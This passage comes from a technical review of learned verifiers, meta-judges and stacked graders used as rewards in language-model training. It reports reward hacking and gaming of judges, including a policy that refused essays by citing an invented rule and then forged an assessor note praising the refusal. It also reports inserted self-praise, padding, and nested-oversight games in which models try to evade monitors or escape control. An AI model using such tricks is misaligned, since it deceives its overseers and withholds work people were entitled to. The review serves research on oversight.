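| With eight readings that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

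Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, and each row from the fourth onwards adds a component to the row above. The second and third rows give a comparison that DeepSeek did not publish. Rewarding good reasons raised the verifier's rejection rate for flawed proofs by 4.8 percentage points. In a set of 94 proofs, that is fewer than five, so the gain could be due to chance.

The mix of training examples mattered more. The hard proofs that Kong and colleagues had sent to experts were mostly flawed, and a verifier trained on them rejected too many proofs. Adding about 1,200 valid proofs raised the balanced F1 from 66.4 to 79.1. Models produced these by repairing flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, and strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs. The answer key for these examples is therefore the opinion of other learned graders, and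 if they all missed a flaw, the verifier learned to accept it.

The expert notes also have a limit, because the meta-verifier's prompt counts any objection the expert did not raise as a false alarm, at least up to the first fatal error. A verifier therefore loses reward for finding a real error the expert overlooked, just as DeepSeek's automatic labels penalise a verifier for finding errors its predecessor missed. Experts are unlikely to overlook the same errors as a language model, though.

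A more serious problem for preventing gaming is that expert notes exist only for proofs that experts have read, so during a policy's training the verifier would have to grade thousands of new proofs without them. The version Kong and colleagues use for their benchmark is given a reference solution but no expert opinion of the proof it is grading. Even with eight readings, it accepts 15% of flawed proofs from models that never trained against it. Kong and colleagues did not train a policy on its verdicts, so we do not know how far that figure would rise.

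### Replacing the top grader with a rule

A rule can grade a verifier's reasons if the verifier gives them in a form that a program can measure. Zhang and colleagues did this for images. If a description asks for a red cup and the picture shows a blue one, their verifier should reject the picture and draw a box around the cup. The rule divides the area of overlap between this box and a reference box by the total area the two boxes cover. The verifier earns the reward for its reasons if the result is at least 0.6.

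For comparison, the team trained the same two models to explain the error in words. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then decided whether each explanation meant the same as a reference explanation. The results on a benchmark of picture checking were almost identical:

| Model | Before training | Rule grades the box | Qwen3-4B grades the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
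| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

The rule was much cheaper. Computing a reward took 0.021 milliseconds instead of 20.2, and each training step took about a fifth less time.

Zhang and colleagues also write that the rule "inherently" prevents reward hacking, but they did not test this. A test would check whether the verifier learned to fool Qwen3-4B, for example by looking for rewards that kept rising while people found the explanations no better. The near-equal scores show no sign of this. But training lasted only 80 steps, and Qwen3-4B was probably harder to fool because it could compare the verifier's explanations with a reference explanation.

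The argument for the rule is still reasonable, since wording cannot affect the score a formula gives. But the rule measures only location. A verifier that draws a box around the cup because it judges the handle to be missing earns the full reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which rewards the verifier for pointing to any spot inside the reference box. That rule worked about as well on the benchmark, but a verifier could sometimes satisfy it by pointing to the largest object in the picture.

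Learned models also helped make this answer key. In some examples, GPT-5 put an error into a correct description and supplied a box for the affected region. In others, a segmentation model outlined an object, which the team then erased from the picture. Because the team planted the errors, no grader had to find them. This is an easy way to build a key, but it covers only the kinds of errors that developers think to plant.

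#### Why multiplying the rewards weakens the signal

Zhang and colleagues worked out how much signal the verifier loses because a wrong verdict reduces the product of the two rewards to zero. Let p be the chance that the verdict on a flawed picture is right. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio of the training updates when the box has its own reward, meaning the squared size of the average update divided by the variance. Multiplying the rewards shrinks the average update to p times its former size, and adds noise because the signal keeps switching on and off. The ratio becomes

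pS / (1 + (1 − p)S).

With S = 1 and p = 0.65, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.48. If a verifier catches only 38.7% of flawed examples, as gpt-oss-120b did with proofs, the ratio falls to 0.24. A verifier therefore learns less about what errors look like when it misses more of them. The real loss may be smaller, because the formula assumes that a good box is no more likely when the verdict is right. That is doubtful, since a verifier that has found the error will usually reject the picture.

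Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to reward verdicts and boxes separately, which they then tested on 400 new flawed pictures, half of them synthetic. On the synthetic half, Qwen3-VL-8B located 37.5% of the errors before training, 66.5% after training with the two rewards multiplied together, and 78.0% after training with separate rewards. Over the same stages, its benchmark score for verdicts rose by only 0.026.

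DeepSeekMath-V2 similarly produced better reports with no change in the accuracy of its scores. The image result is stronger evidence because the team measured the improvement against known errors instead of using the grader that had supplied the reward. Grading a verifier's reasons seems to improve them, but it does much less for the verdicts, which usually provide the policy's reward.

#### Rules that cover part of a task

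In many tasks a rule can check only part of the output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond to the agent's actions. The model can raise a learned judge's score by inserting praise for its own prediction. The developers therefore take part of the reward from a rule, which they call a "stable anchor", that checks content with a single correct value. Inserting praise there does not raise the reward. The rule does not directly protect the rest of the output, which the judge still scores.

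### A model that judges its own judgements

At the other extreme, a single model fills every role in the chain. In 2024 Yuan and colleagues introduced Self-Rewarding, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and is then trained to prefer the answers it scored highly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the model judges its own judgements.

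The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and ran four rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times on a five-point scale. An answer's score was the average of its judgements. The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair consisted of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer.

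To train the judge, the researchers took each prompt and picked the answer whose eleven scores varied most. The model compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The researchers used the results to give each judgement a chess-style rating, then paired the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated one for training. They trained the judge this way only in the first two rounds.

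On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so judging the judgements contributed about 4 of the 16.5 points. On a harder benchmark, the two methods differed by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The starting model had also learned to judge from answers that people had ranked, so the method still relied on some human data. Because GPT-4 decided the win rates, they measure the preferences of another learned judge rather than those of people.

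#### Length and leniency

The judge favoured long answers, so without a correction the answers grew longer each round. The researchers added a rule that treats answers with similar scores as tied. The shortest answer tied for best becomes the preferred example, and the longest answer tied for worst becomes the rejected one. In the fourth round, answers tied for best if their scores were within 40% of the gap between the highest and lowest score, measured from the top. If the scores ran from 3 to 5, every answer above 4.2 counted as tied for best. Answers then averaged about 2,000 characters, compared with 2,200 without the rule.

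The meta-judge shared the judge's bias and preferred longer judgements, so the researchers had to filter out pairs in which the preferred judgement was too long. In their survey, Silva and colleagues report a similar finding from a study by Ma and colleagues, in which meta-judges were about as biased as single judges but handled the order of answers modestly better.

The meta-judge also made the judge more lenient. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices mostly raised the judge's scores. Its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 on answers from the original, untrained model, so the whole rise was inflation rather than better answers. The meta-judge also chose whichever judgement came first more often, with the rate rising from 44% to 68%.

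The researchers write that the order bias hindered improvement in the third round, and that inflated scores made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart. The judge still came to agree more with GPT-4 about which of the original model's answers were best. Its agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

#### A guarantee of consistency

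In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for such loops by proving that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns to it, rather than a judgement the model writes. A penalty keeps each new model close to the last.

With a suitable setting of the penalty, an ideal round of training squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. The more common wrong answer rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three, by which point the right answer has fallen below 2%.

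This model has improved greatly by the measure Fu and colleagues use. They call a model's most likely answer its "optimal" one, and count an update as a failure if that answer's probability stays at or below one half. Their theorem explains how self-rewarding makes a model consistent, which helps when its most common answer is usually right. The theorem does not guarantee that the model's answers agree with an outside check.

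### Adding a few true answers

In the self-judging experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Early results were much the same whether the judge was a copy of the model frozen before training or one whose weights changed with the policy's.

The collapse largely disappeared when the evaluator had a few true answers. For a fraction of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct number into the evaluator's prompt before asking whether the model's answer was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended run with true answers on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%, which is an average of about one true answer per training batch of 96 prompts.

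Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. The form of the reward may also be part of the explanation. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes", so it falls sharply when the evaluator firmly rejects a solution. Suppose that the evaluator has no true answer and a confident phrase raises this probability from 0.90 to 0.99. The reward rises by about 0.1. Now suppose that the evaluator has the true answer, and gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001 and a right one 0.99. The right solution's reward is 9.2 higher. One prompt with a true answer would then push the policy about as hard as a hundred prompts without one.

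These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that 1% may not be enough everywhere. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would remove most of this difference in strength, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out. Their true answers also came from a random sample of the same questions, whereas in practice answer keys often exist only for certain kinds of question. A policy could then learn to solve those and bluff on the others.

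Rentschler and Roberts also combined self-judgement with a complete answer key. They trained a model to answer questions about a text, adding a reward based on its own verdict on whether the text supported the answer. On a separate test of staying faithful to a text, the combination scored 70.4%, against 61.8% for the answer key alone. But average accuracy on the kinds of question it had trained on fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, a drop they could detect only because they had the key. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. They expected some loss from pursuing two aims at once, and did not examine whether the model was gaming its own verdicts.

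A policy can also game an answer key. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the policy's prompt during training and replaced it with a random number in the test. A model trained with the answer key had learned to copy the number and justify it afterwards. A model trained on its own judgement of whether the solution followed logically from the question reached over 80% accuracy in the same test. Unlike the answer key, the model's judgement could distinguish a copied answer from a derived one, at least to some extent.

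### Self-judging loops since 2024

The best case for graders without an answer key comes from *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). They had a model check each step of a solution sixteen times and took the majority verdict on every step. They then trained a smaller grader on the checks that matched the majority. On a benchmark where human experts had marked the first wrong step, this grader scored 67.5, compared with 66.4 for a grader trained on checks that had used the true final answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that knows the answer may pass a faulty step because the final number is right.

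The team also trained a policy using this kind of grader as the reward. That policy averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching the true final answer. Some of the gap is noise, since the policies differed by only one problem on each of two benchmarks, but the learned grader was at least competitive with the answer key.

But when Rahman and colleagues rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own sixteen answers, its performance matched the answer-key run's at first, then collapsed after 150 steps. The policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, much as in the squared-probabilities example. A frozen grader avoids this because the policy cannot change the standard by changing its own answers.

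The frozen grader had other weaknesses. One policy ended its solutions with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The grader judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test questions fell close to zero. When the reward depended partly on the share of correct steps, the policy split easy steps into smaller ones, because one wrong step leaves a share of 75% among four steps but 95% among twenty. When the reward favoured solutions with fewer steps, the policy put everything into a single step. Rahman and colleagues countered these tricks with fixed rules on format and penalties related to the number of steps. The reward used no answer key, but they had one for the test questions, and it showed them when a policy had stopped solving problems.

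In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) made self-judging fail under controlled conditions. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It judged its own answers and was trained to prefer the ones it accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still 20%. When the model was trained on the true answers instead, its acceptance rate barely changed relative to its accuracy. After the self-judged training, models from other developers also accepted more of its wrong answers. When three judges from different model families all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44%.

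Zhou gives a simple limit on the damage. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am,

which can never be more than 1 − a. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. A high starting accuracy is no lasting protection, however. The limit stays low only while accuracy stays high, and in the longer runs of Rentschler and Roberts accuracy rose above 90% before it collapsed.

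Zhou also found that requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Asking the judge to recompute the solution before ruling on an answer did not help, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge that committed to its own answer first supplied the reward, training did not increase the acceptance of wrong answers.

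In effect, the judge writes its own answer key. This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems, far more than the policy whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed. The key would be much worse if the judge could not solve the problems. The method also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most proofs and essays.

Fiction has no correct answer for a judge to commit to. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verdicts about stories began to insert stray symbols into the text. In one story, a journalist had covered small-town oddities for "__+#". The comparison model trained this way also repeated phrases more often than its starting model, with repetition scores of 13.6 and 11.5 respectively. A method that compared stories in pairs and gradually introduced the grading criteria lowered the score to 7.5.

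## Theory: what an added layer of checking can and cannot contribute

When a task has no answer key, such as writing stories, the argument for adding another learned grader is that each check may be easier than the one below it. DeepSeek relied on this assumption when it used a meta-verifier to confirm reported flaws. If the assumption holds at every layer, a modest grader at the top could supervise a much stronger policy at the bottom.

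Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, a training method based on this idea, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A person trains a first model by judging its outputs. That model then helps the person judge a more capable model, which helps with the next. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, the person would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow each character's development, because reading every draft in full would take too long.

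Leike and colleagues support the idea partly with complexity theory. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. This is only an analogy, because a learned grader makes mistakes and the check of a trip does not. Leike and colleagues left open whether one model's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They also warned that if the assistants ignore one aspect of the task, the next model may change that aspect in any direction. A person still gives feedback in every round of their method, whereas DeepSeek used no human labels in its last rounds of proof labelling.

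Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether checking a check is easier. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered directly, some first read two earlier answers with their reasoning, and some also read two critiques of those answers. On 64 mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques, and 93.8% at the next level.

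Some of this gain comes from pooling more people's work, since a critique of critiques takes about five times the effort of one direct answer. A majority vote of five direct answers scored 81.8%, so roughly 9 of the 24 points came from the layers themselves. The last level added only two correct answers on the 64 questions.

The same procedure did little for language models. On mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-14B got right less than 70% of the time, its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique, and to 35.9% with three. At every level, when both inputs were wrong, the model gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. A chain can only correct errors if some layer departs from what it was given, and these layers rarely did. These were small models from 2024, and newer ones may be better critics. The study also included no attempts to fool the critics.

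### Nested oversight as a series of games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a series would succeed if the stronger model did try to evade its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the trusted model, and a Houdini, the stronger model that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

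1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Under nested oversight, the Guard first oversees a model only slightly stronger than itself. If it succeeds, that model becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Using smaller steps makes each one more likely to succeed but requires more of them.

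Which effect is larger depends on which side has the advantage when both have the same general ability. The figures below come from applying the formula of Engels and colleagues to three invented games, assuming that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles.

| Gap in general ability | Advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
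| 1,600 | Guard, by 800 | 1% | 25% | 68% |
| 400 | Guard, by 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 400 | Houdini, by 200 | 3% | 0.8% | 0.05% |

In the first game, nine steps are best and succeed 78% of the time. In the last game, the Guard would probably lose even to a model of its own ability, so each extra step makes success less likely. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the slopes are equal, as they are here, and neither side has an advantage at equal ability.

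They estimated real values by having language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge has to choose between two models arguing opposite sides. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. For a target 400 points above the first Guard, the best number of steps gave these success rates:

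| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks at random wins half the time. All four estimates assume the steps are independent. The Houdinis were also prompted, rather than trained, to evade oversight.

In nested oversight, one failed step compromises all the later ones, whereas a stack of graders that all read the same output and must accept it unanimously stops an error if even one of them notices it. DeepSeek's proof labelling has both structures, because it checks each label with many readings and then uses the labels to train the next verifier.

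### The errors that survive repeated checks

*Odds Law* contains the most optimistic calculation for a stack of graders that must all accept an answer. Suppose each grader accepts a right answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α. By Bayes' rule, one acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by β/α. If the graders err independently, each further acceptance multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the failure rate among accepted answers falls exponentially with the number of graders, k.

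For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and each grader accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. One acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right from 1:1 to about 3.3:1. Ten acceptances raise them to about 170,000:1, a failure rate of 0.0000059.

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Jiangang Han drops the assumption of independence. Some wrong answers fool graders much more often than others, so he gives each wrong answer its own false-accept rate α. All k graders accept that answer with probability α^k. Averaging α^k over all the policy's wrong answers gives m_k. If p is the share of answers that are right before checking, and the graders accept all of those, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

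p / (p + (1 − p) · m_k).

Early graders remove the easy errors, so later graders see mostly the errors that are hard to detect. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 75 are crude and pass each check 10% of the time, while 25 are subtle and pass 90% of the time. The first grader accepts 30 of the 100. Three quarters of those 30 are subtle, so the second grader accepts 70% of them, compared with 30% for the first. After ten graders, about nine wrong answers remain. If the graders' errors were independent and each accepted 30% of wrong answers, the expected number would be 0.0006.

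In Han's own example, half of the answers are right before checking. The false-accept rates have a smooth spread with the same 30% average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Graders | Failure rate if errors are independent | Failure rate if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.047 |
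| 10 | 0.0000059 | 0.018 |

With ten graders, assuming independent errors understates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000. The first grader is exactly as useful as expected, but the next nine are less useful. Once there are many graders, doubling their number cuts failures to about a third in this example. Accepting at most one wrong answer for every thousand right ones would take about 64 graders, compared with six if their errors were independent.

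#### The ceiling set by a blind spot

In that example, every error would eventually meet a grader that rejects it. But suppose a share u of the wrong answers falls in a blind spot common to all the graders, so that α is 1 for those answers. As k grows, the chance of passing every check shrinks towards zero for all the other wrong answers, and m_k approaches u. The share of accepted answers that are right can then never exceed

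p / (p + (1 − p) · u).

If half the answers are right and a tenth of the wrong ones are in the blind spot, the ceiling is 91%. The proof-labelling example had the same proportions, so it had the same ceiling.

A grader with different weaknesses can raise the limit. If it catches half of the errors in the blind spot, the limit rises to 95%, which the original graders could not reach however many readings they did. Yin (2026) adds in *Grading the Graders* that another language model's answer is external to the model being checked but not independent of it, since both models may err for the same reasons. The extent to which their errors overlap has to be measured.

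Han shows that two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but the ceiling is much harder to estimate. In one simulation, he compared errors that the grader always accepts with errors that it accepts 97% of the time. The ceilings are 91% and 100%, but the two cases looked nearly the same with five verdicts per answer and became distinguishable with fifty. Both estimates also require a sample of the policy's own wrong answers, which only an outside check can supply.

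#### When more graders do harm

Graders also reject some right answers, and requiring every grader in a stack to approve an answer increases the number of right answers rejected. In Han's example, a single grader accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, with both rates varying from answer to answer. For 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, his formulas give these results.

| Graders | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
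|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 79% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62% |

The stack is most reliable with five graders. Beyond five, it loses right answers faster than wrong ones, because wrong answers that almost always pass are more common here than right answers that almost always pass. The average grader is still more than twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and if the graders erred independently, that would guarantee that more graders help. Used as a training reward, the stack of twenty would give nothing to 990 of the 1,000 right answers.

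Han proves his formulas, but they assume the graders are interchangeable, so they fit repeated readings by one model better than a panel of different models. His specific numbers depend on the spread of false-accept rates he chose, and he has tested the theory only on synthetic data. The ceiling requires far fewer assumptions, since it follows from any blind spot that all the graders share.

### Grading a report without seeing the work

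In some stacks, each grader receives only the previous grader's output. Mason and Anand (2026) prove in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that adding graders to such a stack never adds information.

One of their examples is the question of what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. A model could describe the study correctly if it exists, or invent the same description if it doesn't. A judge that reads the text but cannot look up the study must treat the two cases alike. A second judge that receives only the first judge's verdict gets the same input in both cases, so it must also treat them alike, and so on up the stack. If the reward comes from the top judge, it is the same in both cases and does not teach the policy to say "I don't know" when the study doesn't exist.

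This theorem is about the paper's definitions, and the paper says the real question is whether they fit actual systems. The theorem is intended for deployed systems with a limited budget for checking. Learned graders that score thousands of outputs during training face a similar limit, but applying the theorem to them is an analogy.

Mason and Anand note that the result does not cover a second grader that rereads the original work. Most trained meta-verifiers, including DeepSeek's, reread it. Such a grader can notice something the first grader missed, although DeepSeek instructs its meta-verifier to look for false alarms, not missed flaws.

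Extra readers should help more with proofs than with factual claims, though this inference goes beyond what Mason and Anand prove. A written proof contains most of what a capable reader needs to judge it. The text about Dr. Yamamoto does not show whether the study exists, so a second reader cannot tell either unless they know the literature or can search it.

Their own remedy is to give the checker another kind of evidence, the model's uncertainty about each word as it wrote. They could verify 30% of the answers from four small models. Using this uncertainty to choose which answers to verify brought accuracy to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when they chose by length. The signal failed on citations because the models were more certain when inventing a reference than when recalling a real one. It is not yet known whether the signal would still work after models were trained against it.

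### What changes when a policy trains against the graders

Han's formula describes a fixed set of answers, but training produces more answers that use tricks the graders accept. If half of the wrong answers fell in the blind spot instead of a tenth, the ceiling in the earlier example would drop from 91% to 67%.

Errors can become harder to detect even when nothing is searching for the verifier's weaknesses. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one verifier, GPT-4o mini, check answers to grade-school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion. The larger model made fewer errors, but they were more convincing. In a test on harder problems, a stronger verifier caught over 90% of the errors, but it also rejected some correct answers,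 since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

Rajput and colleagues also analyse a loop in which a model trains only on corrections to answers that the verifier rejected. If the model initially gets a share q of questions wrong and the verifier accepts a share β of those errors, the loop has no direct way to remove the accepted errors, which make up qβ of all answers. With q = 0.3 and β = 0.4, that is 12%. They never observed this theoretical floor on the error rate in practice because the loop made their real models worse. In one run, the error rate estimated through the verifier stayed near 3% while the true rate rose from 14% to as much as 32%.

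#### When reward rises and correctness falls

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it reinforces the errors that graders accept. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reinforcing these errors lowers correctness. They assume the check accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

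Let A be the share of answers that the check accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The expected reward is A, and the share of right answers is A(1 − h). Over a very small training step, the share of right answers changes by

(1 − h) · ΔA − A · Δh.

Here ΔA and Δh are the changes in A and h. The first term is the gain from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss as hacks displace right answers among those accepted. Correctness therefore falls while reward rises if

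A · Δh > (1 − h) · ΔA.

Suppose the check accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of the accepted answers are hacks. If acceptance rises by one percentage point, correctness falls if the hacked share of accepted answers rises by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

The share of hacked answers can grow even if the check never scores a hack above a right answer. Moya and colleagues give an example in which a policy has only three possible answers: a right one, a hack and one that the check rejects. The hack's probability rises relative to the right answer's whenever the hack is already more likely. By the example's formulas, if the right answer has a probability of 20% and the hack 30%, a training step makes both more likely but raises the hack's probability more. If the probabilities are 30% and 60%, the step makes the right answer less likely while the reward still rises.

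In a neural network, the answers also share weights, so learning to give right answers can either promote or suppress hacks. The outcome depends partly on how common hacks are at the start. In a simple simulated task, correctness fell throughout training when hacks made up half of the accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and rose throughout when they made up 10%. This is a good reason to add a grader before training begins. Even if it cannot remove every hack, it may make hacks rare enough for correctness to rise, at least for a while.

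The condition is a theorem for idealised training, which has exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a check that never changes. A stack of frozen graders that must all accept an answer counts as such a check if its verdicts are deterministic and it rejects no right answers. Real training uses noisy samples and finite steps, so the theorem is only a guide there.

#### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

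Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. When advantages are measured from the group mean, random errors multiply the useful signal by

J = 1 − (false-accept rate) − (false-reject rate).

We can use this formula to find the best number of graders when errors are random. Suppose each grader independently accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If k graders must all accept an answer, J is 0.9^k − 0.3^k. It rises from 0.60 with one grader to 0.72 with two, then falls to 0.70 with three and 0.59 with five. So adding a fifth grader can slow learning even when it makes the accepted answers more reliable.

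An error is far more damaging if the policy can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Final accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the check made no errors. But when a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

A likely reason is that training compares answers within a group, so a trick spreads only if it earns more than the policy's other attempts. A stack of graders might therefore stop a trick without catching it every time, but it protects least on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely succeed. A trick that fools a single grader half the time earns less than honest attempts if the policy solves 80% of problems honestly, but much more if it solves only 10%. In the 10% case, requiring a pass from two independent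 graders, each fooled half the time, would cut the trick's success rate to 25%, which is still higher than the honest rate. Requiring a pass from four would cut it to about 6%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of grader error in a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly. The policy explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward measured whether the explanation named the features of the request that mattered. One faulty grader checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. The policy learned to name eight features when three were enough. The grader's score reached 0.940, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

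Other faults did no harm because they mostly left the ranking of explanations intact. For example, a grader that adds the same bonus to every output has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. An extra layer therefore helps little if it only corrects general leniency. It has to change the ranking of outputs, especially among those the policy can learn to produce.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict the type of failure before training. They wrote test explanations, some of them padded, and counted how often each grader preferred the worse of two. The faulty grader did so 21% of the time. The prediction worked because they had thought to include the trick that the policy later found and had exact scores for comparison. Further runs reproduced the direction of the damage but not its size.

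#### What the graders' own records cannot reveal

Without an outside check, even a complete record of training may not show that something has gone wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every answer accepted by the check used in training is right with a case where some are hacks. Because training doesn't depend on which answers are actually right, it produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both cases, and no monitor that sees only this record can tell them apart. For the same reason, no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking the loss of right answers.

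The argument extends to a stack of graders, since each added grader only adds verdicts to the record that do not depend on the truth. An added grader can still reduce the number of hacks that get through, but the theorem rules out any guarantee that none remain. It does not rule out useful clues, and a monitor that knows something about the task may notice a trick that the graders accept.

Moya and colleagues also tested what a limited outside check can do. They trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a check that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it was an easy hack. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. They then repeated the training, using true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers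 to push the policy away from hacks, and 95.2% of the answers were right.

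## Experiments that train a policy on one judge and score it with another

Essays and medical advice have no answer key that would expose gaming, so researchers usually score the policy's outputs with a stronger judge that wasn't used to compute the reward. That judge may detect the gaming, or the policy may fool it too.

### When the reference taught the training judge

Liu and colleagues got both results with the same reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They trained small Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges. The reference judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

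Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained on these judges eventually received the full 9 points from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried. In all these runs the gaming showed up in the stronger judge's scores, as in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues.

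When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. One of these runs produced the policy that cited an invented rule to avoid writing essays. After refusing, the policy added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, then a note praising the refusal, so that the judge would mistake the note for an assessor's. The judge's prompt stated where the answer began and ended, and included an instruction to give very poor marks to anything written to win a high score. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b still treated the invented rule as real and concluded that the answer contained nothing adversarial. The team rewrote the prompt several times, with rules aimed at this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b continued to miss it.

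The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The trained policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and a little below OpenAI's o3. On harder requests, mostly about software and mathematics, it won 39.1% against a stronger baseline, about the same percentage as the much larger Qwen3-32B.

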